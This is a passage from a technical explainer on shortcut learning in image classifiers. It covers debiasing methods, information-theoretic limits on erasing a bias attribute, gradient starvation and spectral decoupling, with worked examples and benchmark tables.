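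A procedure with a built-in preference for shape can still do well on the animal task, but it will do badly on the scene task. If both laboratories start from the same network trained on other pictures, this may help one of them, but it doesn't avoid the trade-off.

The third step depends on the procedure receiving only images and labels. If a person at one laboratory adds the instruction "ignore the background", the other laboratory would add "ignore the animal", and the two would no longer supply the same input. Group DRO also receives a record of the background, but uses it only to sort images into groups. Some other methods use the record to remove information about the background from what the network computes.

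### Erasing the background

A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its last layer uses this list to choose a label. Erasure methods train the network so that the representation Z helps to predict the label Y but contains no information about the bias attribute A. The usual measure is mutual information. I(Z;Y) is the reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from knowing Z, so I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Li and colleagues proved a limit on what erasure can achieve:

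I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

The last term is the conditional entropy, which is low when the bias is strong. The following proof is shorter than theirs, and it holds for any discrete variables:

1. I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z; Y and A together), because Z tells at least as much about the pair as about Y alone.
2. I(Z; Y and A together) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A), by the chain rule of mutual information. The last term is what Z adds about the label when the background is already known.
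3. I(Z;Y|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) ≤ H(Y|A), because entropy is never negative.

In the fully biased set, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit without the background and 0 bits with it, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A). The representation can carry no more information about the animal than about the background. A limit on information also limits accuracy. The last column below gives the highest accuracy that any classifier using Z can reach on pictures like the training ones, when cats and dogs are equally common:

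| Training set | Uncertainty about the label given the background (bits) | Background information left in Z (bits) | Most label information possible (bits) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully biased | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Fully biased | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Fully biased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Five counterexamples in 1,000 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 62% |
| Background unrelated to the animal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

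Erasing all information about the background from a fully biased training set leaves a classifier that can only guess the animal. Adding five counterexamples hardly changes this. Complete erasure reduces accuracy unless the background and the animal are only loosely related.

This does not rule out a good model. Suppose Z is a perfect shape detector that outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. In the fully biased set, it outputs +1 exactly when the picture is indoors, so it carries 1 bit of information about the background. When measured on target data with four equal groups, the same detector carries 1 bit about the animal and none about the background.

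The bound therefore shows that erasure is the wrong objective for this training set. Erasure penalises a shape detector as heavily as a background detector, and a model can avoid the penalty completely only by discarding the label as well. I(Z;A) measured on a fully biased training set is also a poor measure of whether debiasing has worked, because a perfect model would have the highest possible value, so accuracy on counterexamples is a better test.

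### Tests without any counterexamples

Li and colleagues tried six methods on their CelebA training set without counterexamples, in which every blond person is a woman and everyone else is a man. The balanced test had 720 images, and 360 of these were counterexamples. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Method | Balanced test | Counterexamples | Information about sex in the representation (nats) |
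|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0.57 |
| Learning Not to Learn (LNL) | 64.8% | 29.7% | 0.56 |
| Domain-independent training | 66.8% | 33.9% | 0.55 |
| Learning from Failure | 64.4% | 30.5% | 0.57 |
| EnD | 66.5% | 31.3% | 0.57 |
| CSAD | 63.2% | 29.1% | 0.55 |
| Bias-contrastive learning | 65.3% | 33.4% | 0.56 |

No method clearly improved on ordinary training. The best result on the balanced test was 0.7 points higher, and four of the six methods were more than two points worse on counterexamples. The values in the last column can't exceed 0.57 nats, the total uncertainty about sex in this training set, and they are close to that limit, so the representations kept nearly all the information about sex. As explained above, that alone wouldn't show that the methods failed, but the accuracy on counterexamples does.

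The methods fail in different ways. LNL and CSAD try to reduce the information about the attribute directly, so the bound applies to them most clearly. Domain-independent training uses a separate output layer for each value of the attribute. In the cats and dogs example, the indoor layer would be trained only on cats and could label everything "cat". Bias-contrastive learning brings together the representations of examples that share a label but differ in the bias attribute, and a fully biased set contains no such pairs.

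The same methods did even worse on Adult, a set of census records in which the label is income and the bias attribute is sex. None of the six methods scored above 50.8% on the balanced test or 1.4% on the counterexamples, compared with 50.6% and 1.2% for ordinary training. The networks apparently predicted income almost entirely from sex, whereas the portrait networks had learned something about hair.

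Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the bias on coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour, with random variation around it, so at zero variance the colour determined the digit exactly. Earlier papers had tested variances between 0.02 and 0.05, where debiasing methods clearly beat ordinary training. Below 0.02 their advantage fell sharply, and at zero every method was close to chance.

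For each method, Li and colleagues located a breaking point, the largest variance at which the method was no longer significantly better than ordinary training in a statistical test over 15 runs. The breaking point was 0.002 for CSAD, 0.007 for BackMI (another method that reduces mutual information), 0.009 for LNL and 0.012 for EnD. A lower breaking point means the method tolerates a stronger bias. LNL and EnD performed about equally well under moderate bias, so results from that range can't show which will keep working as the bias grows.

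Outside data can change the result. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, show that a method can remove the bias completely and still predict the label as well as possible only if the attribute doesn't determine the label in some other distribution of the data. They then built a filter that redraws a portrait to make the person's sex neutral while changing as little else as possible. Training the filter requires labels for sex but not for hair colour.

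Training the filter on the fully biased portraits alone gave 32.2% accuracy on counterexamples, no better than ordinary training. Adding portraits from another collection raised accuracy to 47.2%, and adding synthetic portraits raised it to 48.1%. Both are large improvements but remain slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. On the census records, outside data raised accuracy on counterexamples from 0.6% to 57.6%. These outside data were the original training records without their income labels, and they included the combinations missing from the biased set.

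### Tests with some combinations missing

Other researchers have removed some combinations of label and attribute while keeping enough variety that the bias is incomplete. Tsirigotis and colleagues used photographs of a robot arm holding an object, with the object's shape as the label and its colour as the bias attribute. During training, each shape appeared in only two to five of six colours, and the test included all combinations equally. Because different shapes could share a colour, colour alone did not determine the shape. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test, in per cent:

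| Colours per shape in training | Test images with a combination seen in training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Logit correction | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 31.3 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 91.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 94.6 | 98.1 |

Ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice scored about as high as the share of test images whose combinations of shape and colour had appeared in training. A network that recognised all of those images and none of the others would get the same score. Logit correction, a form of product-of-experts training, helped only when each shape appeared in five of the six colours during training.

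The last column shows the researchers' own method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It first trains a network on the images without their labels, then uses this network to make biased predictions and to initialize the main network. After further tests, Tsirigotis and colleagues attributed the gains on this task to the pretraining, not the logit adjustment. On the cats and dogs set, the adjustment would have the same problem as other product-of-experts methods. The score used to choose uLA's settings would also be undefined if the biased predictions were all correct, because it averages accuracy over every pairing of a true label with a biased prediction, and the mismatched pairings would have no examples.

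*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 algorithms, including Group DRO, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and IRM, by training more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets. Retraining the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points when the main problem was a spurious correlation and 11.9 points when it was unequal class sizes. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the test data contained attributes missing from training. The paper concludes that existing methods have made no progress on this last problem, although on one of the three datasets of that kind the best algorithm scored 33.1%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary training.

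That evidence is only indirectly relevant to the fully biased case. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the new attribute might be a background that never appeared in training, whereas the cats and dogs set contains both backgrounds but only one animal with each. The researchers also withheld the attributes from the algorithms, so group-based methods had to balance the classes instead. Balancing the classes would change nothing in the cats and dogs set, which already has 500 of each animal.

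Recent methods still need a minority of counterexamples. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) infers which examples belong to the majority and minority groups and samples evenly from both. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, assume that each class has a majority and a minority group. They train a deliberately biased network, record its loss on each example throughout training, and cluster the examples into high-loss and low-loss groups. High-loss examples get priority in a smaller training set. On coloured digits with 0.5% counterexamples, training on a tenth of the data chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 56.6% for ordinary class-balanced training on all the data.

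On a fully biased set, the clustering algorithm would still divide the examples into two clusters, but the high-loss cluster would contain only unusual or unclear bias-aligned pictures. Debiasing can also fail when the set contains some counterexamples. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with more than one bias attribute, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* found that most debiasing methods gave worse results than no debiasing.

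## How training comes to prefer the easy feature

The 1,000 photographs of indoor cats and outdoor dogs fit the shape rule and the background rule equally well, but networks trained on such data usually learn the easier rule. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts from small random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The network therefore tends to learn features that lower the loss quickly before it learns others. Once such a feature has made the loss small, training has little loss left to reduce by learning a second one.

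### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Researchers have defined "simple" in several ways. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. The decision boundary separates the inputs a model assigns to one class from those it assigns to the other.

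The artificial data contain two kinds of input coordinate. On a linear coordinate, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut separates them. On a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in k separate bands, and separating them takes k − 1 cuts.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on a dataset with one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate lowered the network's score to 0.5 (chance), while shuffling all 49 others at once left it at 1.0 (perfect) and hardly changed the logits. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. When the researchers removed the linear coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which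 shows that they could learn the slabs.

The MNIST/CIFAR pairs gave the same result with images. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another test, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-slab coordinate could predict all of them, so the training set contained counterexamples to the linear rule. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on new data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. On the paper's datasets, combining several independently trained networks did not make them use the complex features, and neither did adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered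 to cause mistakes.

A three-slab example shows where the preference comes from. Suppose the linear coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The slab coordinate is 0 for one class, and for the other it is −1 or +1 equally often. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the coordinate's value. That average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab coordinate, because the slab's −1 and +1 values cancel out.

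A network can learn the slab only through its nonlinear units, but in those units, too, the weights on the linear coordinate grow faster. Shah and colleagues proved this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights are still close to their starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is similar to the logistic loss.

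Researchers cannot count the linear pieces needed to recognise a cat, so studies of real images need another measure of how easy a feature is. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes experiments that tested how easily a linear classifier could read each feature from an untrained network. When several features predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easiest to read before training.

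### Gradient starvation

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), has a slope that shrinks as the margin m grows. Each example's influence on the weights is proportional to

sigmoid(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the margin m is about 0, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If the background has already brought the margin to 5, each photograph changes the weights, including those that could learn the animal's shape, about one seventy-fifth as much as it did at the start.

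Suppose a linear model receives two numbers for each photograph, a background cue of ±1 and a shape cue of ±0.2, both with the same sign as the label. Each training step changes the background weight five times as much as the shape weight. The background's input is also five times as large, so it contributes 25 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, the background supplies 4.81 of it and shape supplies 0.19. For a cat in a garden, the background's contribution changes sign and the margin becomes −4.62, so the model confidently misclassifies the photograph. Without the background cue, the model would still reach a margin of 5 using shape, but it would need about 26 times as many steps.

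This loss of training signal is called *gradient starvation*. The paper *Gradient Starvation* demonstrates it on points in a plane, using a network with 500 hidden units. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. The network now used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

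The paper's formal definition applies to a linearised network, one so wide that its output stays close to a linear function of its weights throughout training. Let Φ be the matrix that records how much each example's logit changes with each weight at the start, and let Y be the diagonal matrix of labels. A singular value decomposition splits their product into separate directions:

YΦ = USVᵀ

Each direction is a feature. Its singular value sⱼ is its strength, and column j of U records how much of it each example contains. The network's response to the feature is a weighted sum of the margins:

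zⱼ = U₁ⱼm₁ + … + Uₙⱼmₙ

Write zⱼ* for the response at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

In other words, making feature i stronger makes the trained network respond less to feature j.

Theorem 2 in the paper concerns a linearised network trained on two classes with cross-entropy and weight decay. It has two features with s₁² > s₂², coupled by a small amount δ:

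U = [ √(1 − δ²), −δ ; δ, √(1 − δ²) ]

Under these assumptions dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, so the response to the weaker feature decreases as the stronger feature gets stronger. The theorem establishes the direction of this effect but does not show that the response falls to zero.

The theorem also describes a different situation from the cats and dogs. A small δ means that each feature occurs mainly in its own examples, whereas every photograph in the fully biased set contains both cues. If the two cues never vary independently, as in the worked example with ±1 and ±0.2, the decomposition merges them into a single feature, so there are no longer two features to compare. The theorem supports the general mechanism but doesn't settle the fully biased case. The paper's proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits so that the training signal fades less.

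### A shortcut and an XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the competition between two features through a whole training run of a nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

y = −x₁x₂

The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers. It is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, the counterexamples, where it has the opposite sign. The remaining numbers are random noise.

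The network has p ReLU units, and both of its layers are trainable:

f(x) = (1/p) × [a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₚ ReLU(wₚ·x)]

Training uses the logistic loss and a fresh batch of examples at every step. The theorem needs the following conditions, where C is a large constant and "≪" means that the ratio of the left side to the right side tends to zero as d grows:

| Quantity | Condition |
|---|---|
| Learning rate η | log(d) × d^(−C) ≪ η ≪ 1/log³(d) |
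| Number of units p | log⁵(d) ≪ p ≪ d^C |
| Size of the starting weights θ | d^(−C/2) ≪ θ ≪ log^(−5C)(d) |
| Batch size m | m ≫ d log⁶(d)/θ² |
| Share of counterexamples λ | λ ≪ 1/log(d) |

With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network's accuracy after T steps is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on bias-aligned examples and at most d^(−C) on counterexamples. T is of order log(d)/η if the starting weights shrink like a power of 1/d, and smaller by a factor of log log(d) if they shrink only like a power of 1/log(d). Accuracy on counterexamples therefore tends to zero as d grows, although a number of steps of the same order would be enough to learn the XOR if the shortcut were absent.

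The proof divides training into three phases:

1. Phase Ia lasts about √(log(d)/d)/η steps. Each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight a, so that the two start to reinforce each other.
2. Phase Ib lasts about log log(d)/η steps. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow by a similar percentage per step, but they receive an extra push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the shortcut on nearly all inputs.
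3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The margins on bias-aligned examples are now large, which slows the growth of the shortcut and suppresses the growth of the XOR weights exponentially.

In Phase II, with γ as the average size of the margins, each step changes a shortcut weight w by about

η × w × (1 − λ − sigmoid(γ))

For large γ, 1 − sigmoid(γ) is close to e^(−γ), so the shortcut keeps growing only while e^(−γ) exceeds λ. The phase ends when γ reaches about log log(d), where e^(−γ) equals 1/log(d). This is why the theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d).

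The theorem assumes λ is above zero, so a fully biased training set is its limiting case. It covers training only up to step T, so it does not rule out that the network learns the XOR later.

### When the share of counterexamples stays constant

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the XOR does emerge later if λ stays constant as d grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of counterexamples, several units began to learn the XOR around step 500. The shortcut weights grew and then shrank, but did not disappear. The units separated into two groups, one for the XOR and one for the shortcut.

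A simplified calculation for a single unit explains the delay. Bias-aligned examples pull the shortcut weight up, and counterexamples pull it down. The two pulls balance at a margin of

γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Both kinds of example favour the XOR, so their pulls on the XOR weight add up instead of cancelling. That weight grows at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*, and it overtakes the shortcut after a training time of

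τ* = log(√γ* / starting XOR weight) / R

Training time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a starting XOR weight of 0.01, the formula gives:

| Counterexamples | Growth rate R | Time until the XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.396 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |
| none | 0 | never |

Without counterexamples, the shortcut's margin keeps growing, and the gradient on the XOR weight shrinks towards zero. The calculation ignores the effect of the XOR weight on the margins until the two are nearly equal. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the proof for a full network open.

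Earlier experiments support this. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on harder functions. In one task, the intended feature was the product of ten inputs and the shortcut was the product of four others. The networks learned the intended feature later when the shortcut was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and the delay rose abruptly beyond a certain correlation. Given unlimited fresh data, a network still learned the intended feature perfectly when only 1% of the examples were counterexamples, but it also kept the shortcut, mostly in separate units. In some tasks the network learned both features at the same time, which is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice that rely on a network having learned only the shortcut early in training.

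### Why small weights favour large cues

Weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, is a common protection against overfitting, but it can make a model rely more on the bias attribute. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. To measure reliance on the background, they put an unrelated object in front of it and calculated

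C = covariance of the model's new output with the original label

In this setting, the label depends only on the object, plus noise. Without a penalty and with enough data, the average C is zero, because the background doesn't help predict the label in examples where it varies separately from the object. With a penalty on the squared weights, C can become positive, because when two cues are equal, giving each a weight of 0.5 produces the same output as giving one a weight of 1, but reduces the sum of the squared weights from 1 to 0.5.

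For large datasets, Bombari and Mondelli proved that C is close to

θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, P keeps only the background inputs, and τ increases with the penalty. They also derived an upper limit on C that rises with the largest eigenvalue of the background's covariance. This gives another meaning to "simple", since the eigenvalue is large when the background's pixels vary together in a few consistent patterns. In photographs of boats and trucks, evening out that variation reduced the model's reliance on the background.

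Choosing the penalty by ordinary test accuracy does not avoid the problem. Under the paper's conditions, which include plenty of data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. Removing the penalty may not help a large model either. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a model with many random nonlinear features behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even when it is trained without one.

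Their main theorem requires Σ to be invertible, which excludes fully biased data. If colour and digit have a correlation of α, the share of the variation in colour that the digit does not explain is 1 − α², which is zero in a fully biased set. Every way of dividing the weight between the cues then fits the data equally well. Adding a very small penalty on the squared weights selects the division with the smallest sum of squares. If the shape cue is ±1 and the background cue is ±2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, and the background supplies four fifths of the output.

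A shortcut can save weight even when the intended feature is just as linear, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed. They observed that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more images. It can therefore save weight by using the shortcut for the majority and the intended feature for the few counterexamples. For a shortcut with values of ±1 and a classifier that separates the data with the smallest possible weights, they proved

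shortcut weight ≥ 1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

Here ‖w_min‖ is the size of the weights needed to classify the counterexamples by the intended feature, and ‖w_all‖ is the size needed for all the examples. As the counterexamples disappear, the ratio falls to zero and the limit approaches 1. A shortcut weight of 1 is enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1 when the shortcut points to the wrong class. Simplicity bias is therefore only one reason a network may prefer the background.

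### Absent or outweighed

A network that fails on counterexamples may never have learned the intended feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. To tell which, researchers can freeze every layer except the last and train a new last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. If the network then does well on counterexamples, it had already learned the intended feature but gave more weight to the easy one.

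Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found both situations in fully biased sets. On Waterbirds with every counterexample removed, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could clearly recognise the birds, but it had already learned to recognise many objects from ImageNet, a large photo collection, before this training.

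In their tests with paired images, the models started from random weights. The top half of each image was a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, the intended feature, was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. With no counterexamples, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. Training a new last layer recovered high accuracy with digits and clothing, but not with cars and trucks. With 1% counterexamples, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions.

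*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) looks more closely at what such a network loses. In training, one digit always accompanied photographs of cars or cats, and another always accompanied photographs of trucks or dogs. The digit therefore separated cars from trucks, but the network still had to use the photograph to separate cars from cats. When Du mixed the digits and photographs freely, the network named the right class in only 49.2% of cases, but told vehicles from animals in 96.8%. A new last layer raised class accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had kept the distinction between vehicles and animals, which it needed in training, but had lost part of what distinguishes cars from trucks and cats from dogs, which the digit made unnecessary.

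Noise in the labels can make the loss worse. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied a two-layer linear network and found that the best fit to the training data gives the intended feature a share of

(bias noise)² / ((intended noise)² + (bias noise)²)

where each noise term measures how loosely that cue and the label are connected. In a fully biased set the bias noise is zero. If the intended feature is even slightly unreliable, as lungs are when an infected patient's radiograph looks normal, its share is zero as well. In experiments with pretrained networks, further training actually damaged the useful features when the intended feature was the noisier one.

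If the intended feature is present but outweighed, fitting a new last layer to a few examples from the missing groups may be enough. Refitting it on the fully biased set provides no training signal that favours shape. If the feature is absent, a new last layer cannot amplify it, so the makers have to change how the earlier layers learn or start from a network that already has the feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes the second situation, since the XOR weights hardly grow, while their simulations with a constant share of counterexamples resemble the first.

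## Penalising confident outputs with spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy for gradient starvation, stops the network from becoming very confident about its training pictures. If the background can no longer bring the loss close to zero, training may still push the network to learn the animal's shape. The method needs no group labels or second network, and because it doesn't search for counterexamples, it still has an effect on a fully biased training set. It makes the logits smaller, but it is less clear that it changes which cue produces them.

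### The penalised loss

In *Gradient Starvation*, the researchers replace ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) × logit²

Training minimises the sum of this loss over all examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
for images, labels in batches:        # labels are +1 or -1
    logits = network(images)
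    loss = mean(log(1 + exp(-labels * logits)))
    loss = loss + (lam / 2) * mean(logits ** 2)
    update the weights to reduce the loss
```

Because the labels are +1 and −1, the squared logit equals the squared margin m². Cross-entropy pushes the margin up with a force of 1/(1 + e^m), the factor that measures an example's influence on the weights. The penalty pushes it down with a force of λm. The two forces balance when

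1/(1 + e^m) = λm

| λ | Margin at the balance point | Probability of the right label | Cross-entropy's gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 0 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |

With λ = 0.1, the margin stays near 1.63 and the gradient weight near 0.16 instead of falling towards zero. The penalty therefore preserves much of the signal from cross-entropy, but at a margin of 1.63 it also cancels that signal exactly, so a photograph with that margin no longer changes the network's weights. The network can learn something new from the preserved signal only while some photographs are above or below that margin.

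A second version of the method pulls the logits towards a target γ instead of towards zero:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) × (logit − γ)²

Each class has its own λ and γ, so a two-class task has four settings to tune. The researchers used this version on CelebA, where one class is much larger than the other.

### The chess book with red arrows

*Gradient Starvation* explains the purpose of the penalty with a thought experiment from earlier work. A chess book shows many games and marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can get every move in the book right by learning either to play chess or to follow the arrows, and it usually learns to follow the arrows because that is simpler. The researchers think the problem is that the network never learns chess, which it could have learned from the book and needs for new games, where there are no arrows. They see no harm in its learning the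 arrows too. Spectral decoupling should make the network learn both.

This comparison fits some biases better than others. In a new game the arrow is missing, so even a little knowledge of chess can determine the move. A photograph of a cat in a garden still has a background, which suggests the wrong answer, like an arrow pointing to a losing move. The network must both know what a cat looks like and give the animal's shape more weight than the background.

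The researchers also argue more directly that, partway through training, a network can reduce its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The first option also raises the margins of other examples that contain the feature, which greatly increases the penalty if those margins are already large. Learning a new feature avoids this increase. In the cats and dogs set, however, every photograph contains the background cue, so all the margins can reach the balance point together without the network learning a new feature.

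### Where the decoupling comes from

The method's name comes from a calculation for linearised networks. As before, Φ records how much each logit changes with each weight, Y holds the labels, and YΦ = USVᵀ splits the training data into features with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on. Let θ be the change in the weights since the start of training, and measure the logits from their starting values. The margins are then m = YΦθ. The researchers rewrite the training problem using one number α per example, which mathematicians call the dual form:

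1. For any margin m, the logistic loss equals the largest value of H(α) − αm for α between 0 and 1, where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). The best α is 1/(1 + e^m), so it is the same gradient weight as above.
2. With ordinary weight decay, training minimises the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². For fixed values of α, the best weights are θ = (1/λ)(YΦ)ᵀα.
3. Substituting these weights leaves a problem in α alone, to maximise the sum of H(α) minus (1/2λ) αᵀUS²Uᵀα. If α follows the slope of this expression at rate η, it changes according to

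   dα/dt = η × [log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) US²Uᵀα]

4. The matrix US²Uᵀ usually has entries off its diagonal, so the change in one example's α depends on the α of other examples. This is the coupling that lets a strong feature starve a weak one.
5. Spectral decoupling uses (λ/2)‖Φθ‖² instead, which equals (λ/2)‖SVᵀθ‖². It penalises each direction in proportion to the square of its strength. The best weights are now θ = (1/λ)VS⁻¹Uᵀα, and when we substitute them, S and U cancel:

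   dα/dt = η × [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

Each example's α now follows the same equation, independently of the others. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the balance condition from the table, so every training example ends with the same margin. The network's final response to feature j is that margin multiplied by the sum of column j of U. This response no longer depends on the strength of any feature, so no feature starves another.

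The researchers illustrate this with two data points, using U = [0.8, −0.6; 0.6, 0.8] and s₂ = 2, while they raise s₁ from 2 to 6. Solving the equations for one choice of settings gives:

| Method | Response to feature 2 when s₁ = 2 | Response to feature 2 when s₁ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The result has limits even for linearised networks. Step 5 divides by every singular value, so none of them can be zero. The network must also be able to set the margin of each training example separately. And the decoupled equation describes α in the dual problem, which reaches the same end point as ordinary training but may take a different path. Real gradient descent on the weights changes the margins according to

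dm/dt = η × US²Uᵀ(α − λm)

The coupling matrix is still there, so strong features still develop first. If training stops early, the weak features may not have caught up.

### Two cues that always agree

The theory has a more basic problem with a fully biased training set. If every entry in a column of U is positive, that feature agrees with the label in every example. The columns of U are orthogonal, and two columns with only positive entries can't be, so at most one feature, in the theory's sense, can agree with every label. The background and the animal's shape both agree with every label, so they can't be two separate features in the theory.

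Suppose a linear model starts with weights of zero, and every photograph has a background cue of ±3 and a shape cue of ±1, both with the sign of the label. Each training step changes the two weights by

background step = 3 × η × (α − λm)

shape step = 1 × η × (α − λm)

The penalty changes only the factor in brackets, which both steps share, so the contributions to the margin stay at 9:1, the square of the ratio between the cues.

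| | Ordinary training, stopped at a margin of 5 | Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Background's contribution | 4.50 | 1.47 |
| Shape's contribution | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Margin for a cat in a garden | −4.00 | −1.31 |
| Probability of "cat" for that photograph | 2% | 21% |

The penalised model makes the same mistake with less confidence. Its average loss on counterexamples falls from 4.02 to 1.55, while its accuracy on them stays at 0%. Someone who looked only at the loss could mistake this for successful debiasing.

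In this example YΦ has one feature, which combines the two cues in a 3:1 ratio. Replacing one unit of background weight with three units of shape weight leaves every training logit unchanged. The loss and the penalty therefore stay the same, so gradient descent does not favour the exchange.

Decoupling can act only if the relative strength of the cues varies between photographs. The pictures need not include counterexamples for this. The table below adds two sets in which both cues always have the right sign, but one of them is weaker in half of the photographs. The last two columns show how each model classifies a new counterexample with a background cue of 3 and a shape cue of 1:

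| Background cue in training | Shape cue in training | What spectral decoupling relies on | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 3 | always 1 | 90% background | wrong | wrong |
| 3 or 1 | always 1 | shape only | wrong | right |
| always 3 | 1 or 0.5 | background only | wrong | wrong |

These results follow from the equal margins. In the second row, a model that gives any weight to the background has a larger margin where the background is strong, and the penalty removes that difference. In the third row, the same mechanism removes the weight on the shape. So spectral decoupling favours the steadier cue in this linear model. In real photographs, the steadier cue could easily be the background, since animals turn, curl up and hide behind furniture.

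### Results with counterexamples in training

The best-known successes of spectral decoupling come from training sets that contain counterexamples. The middle column gives the results of ordinary training, or of weight decay for the prostate images:

| Test | Without the penalty | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, accuracy with colour mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 40.4% | 83.2% |
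| Prostate images with cutouts, accuracy | 75.2% | 83.7% |

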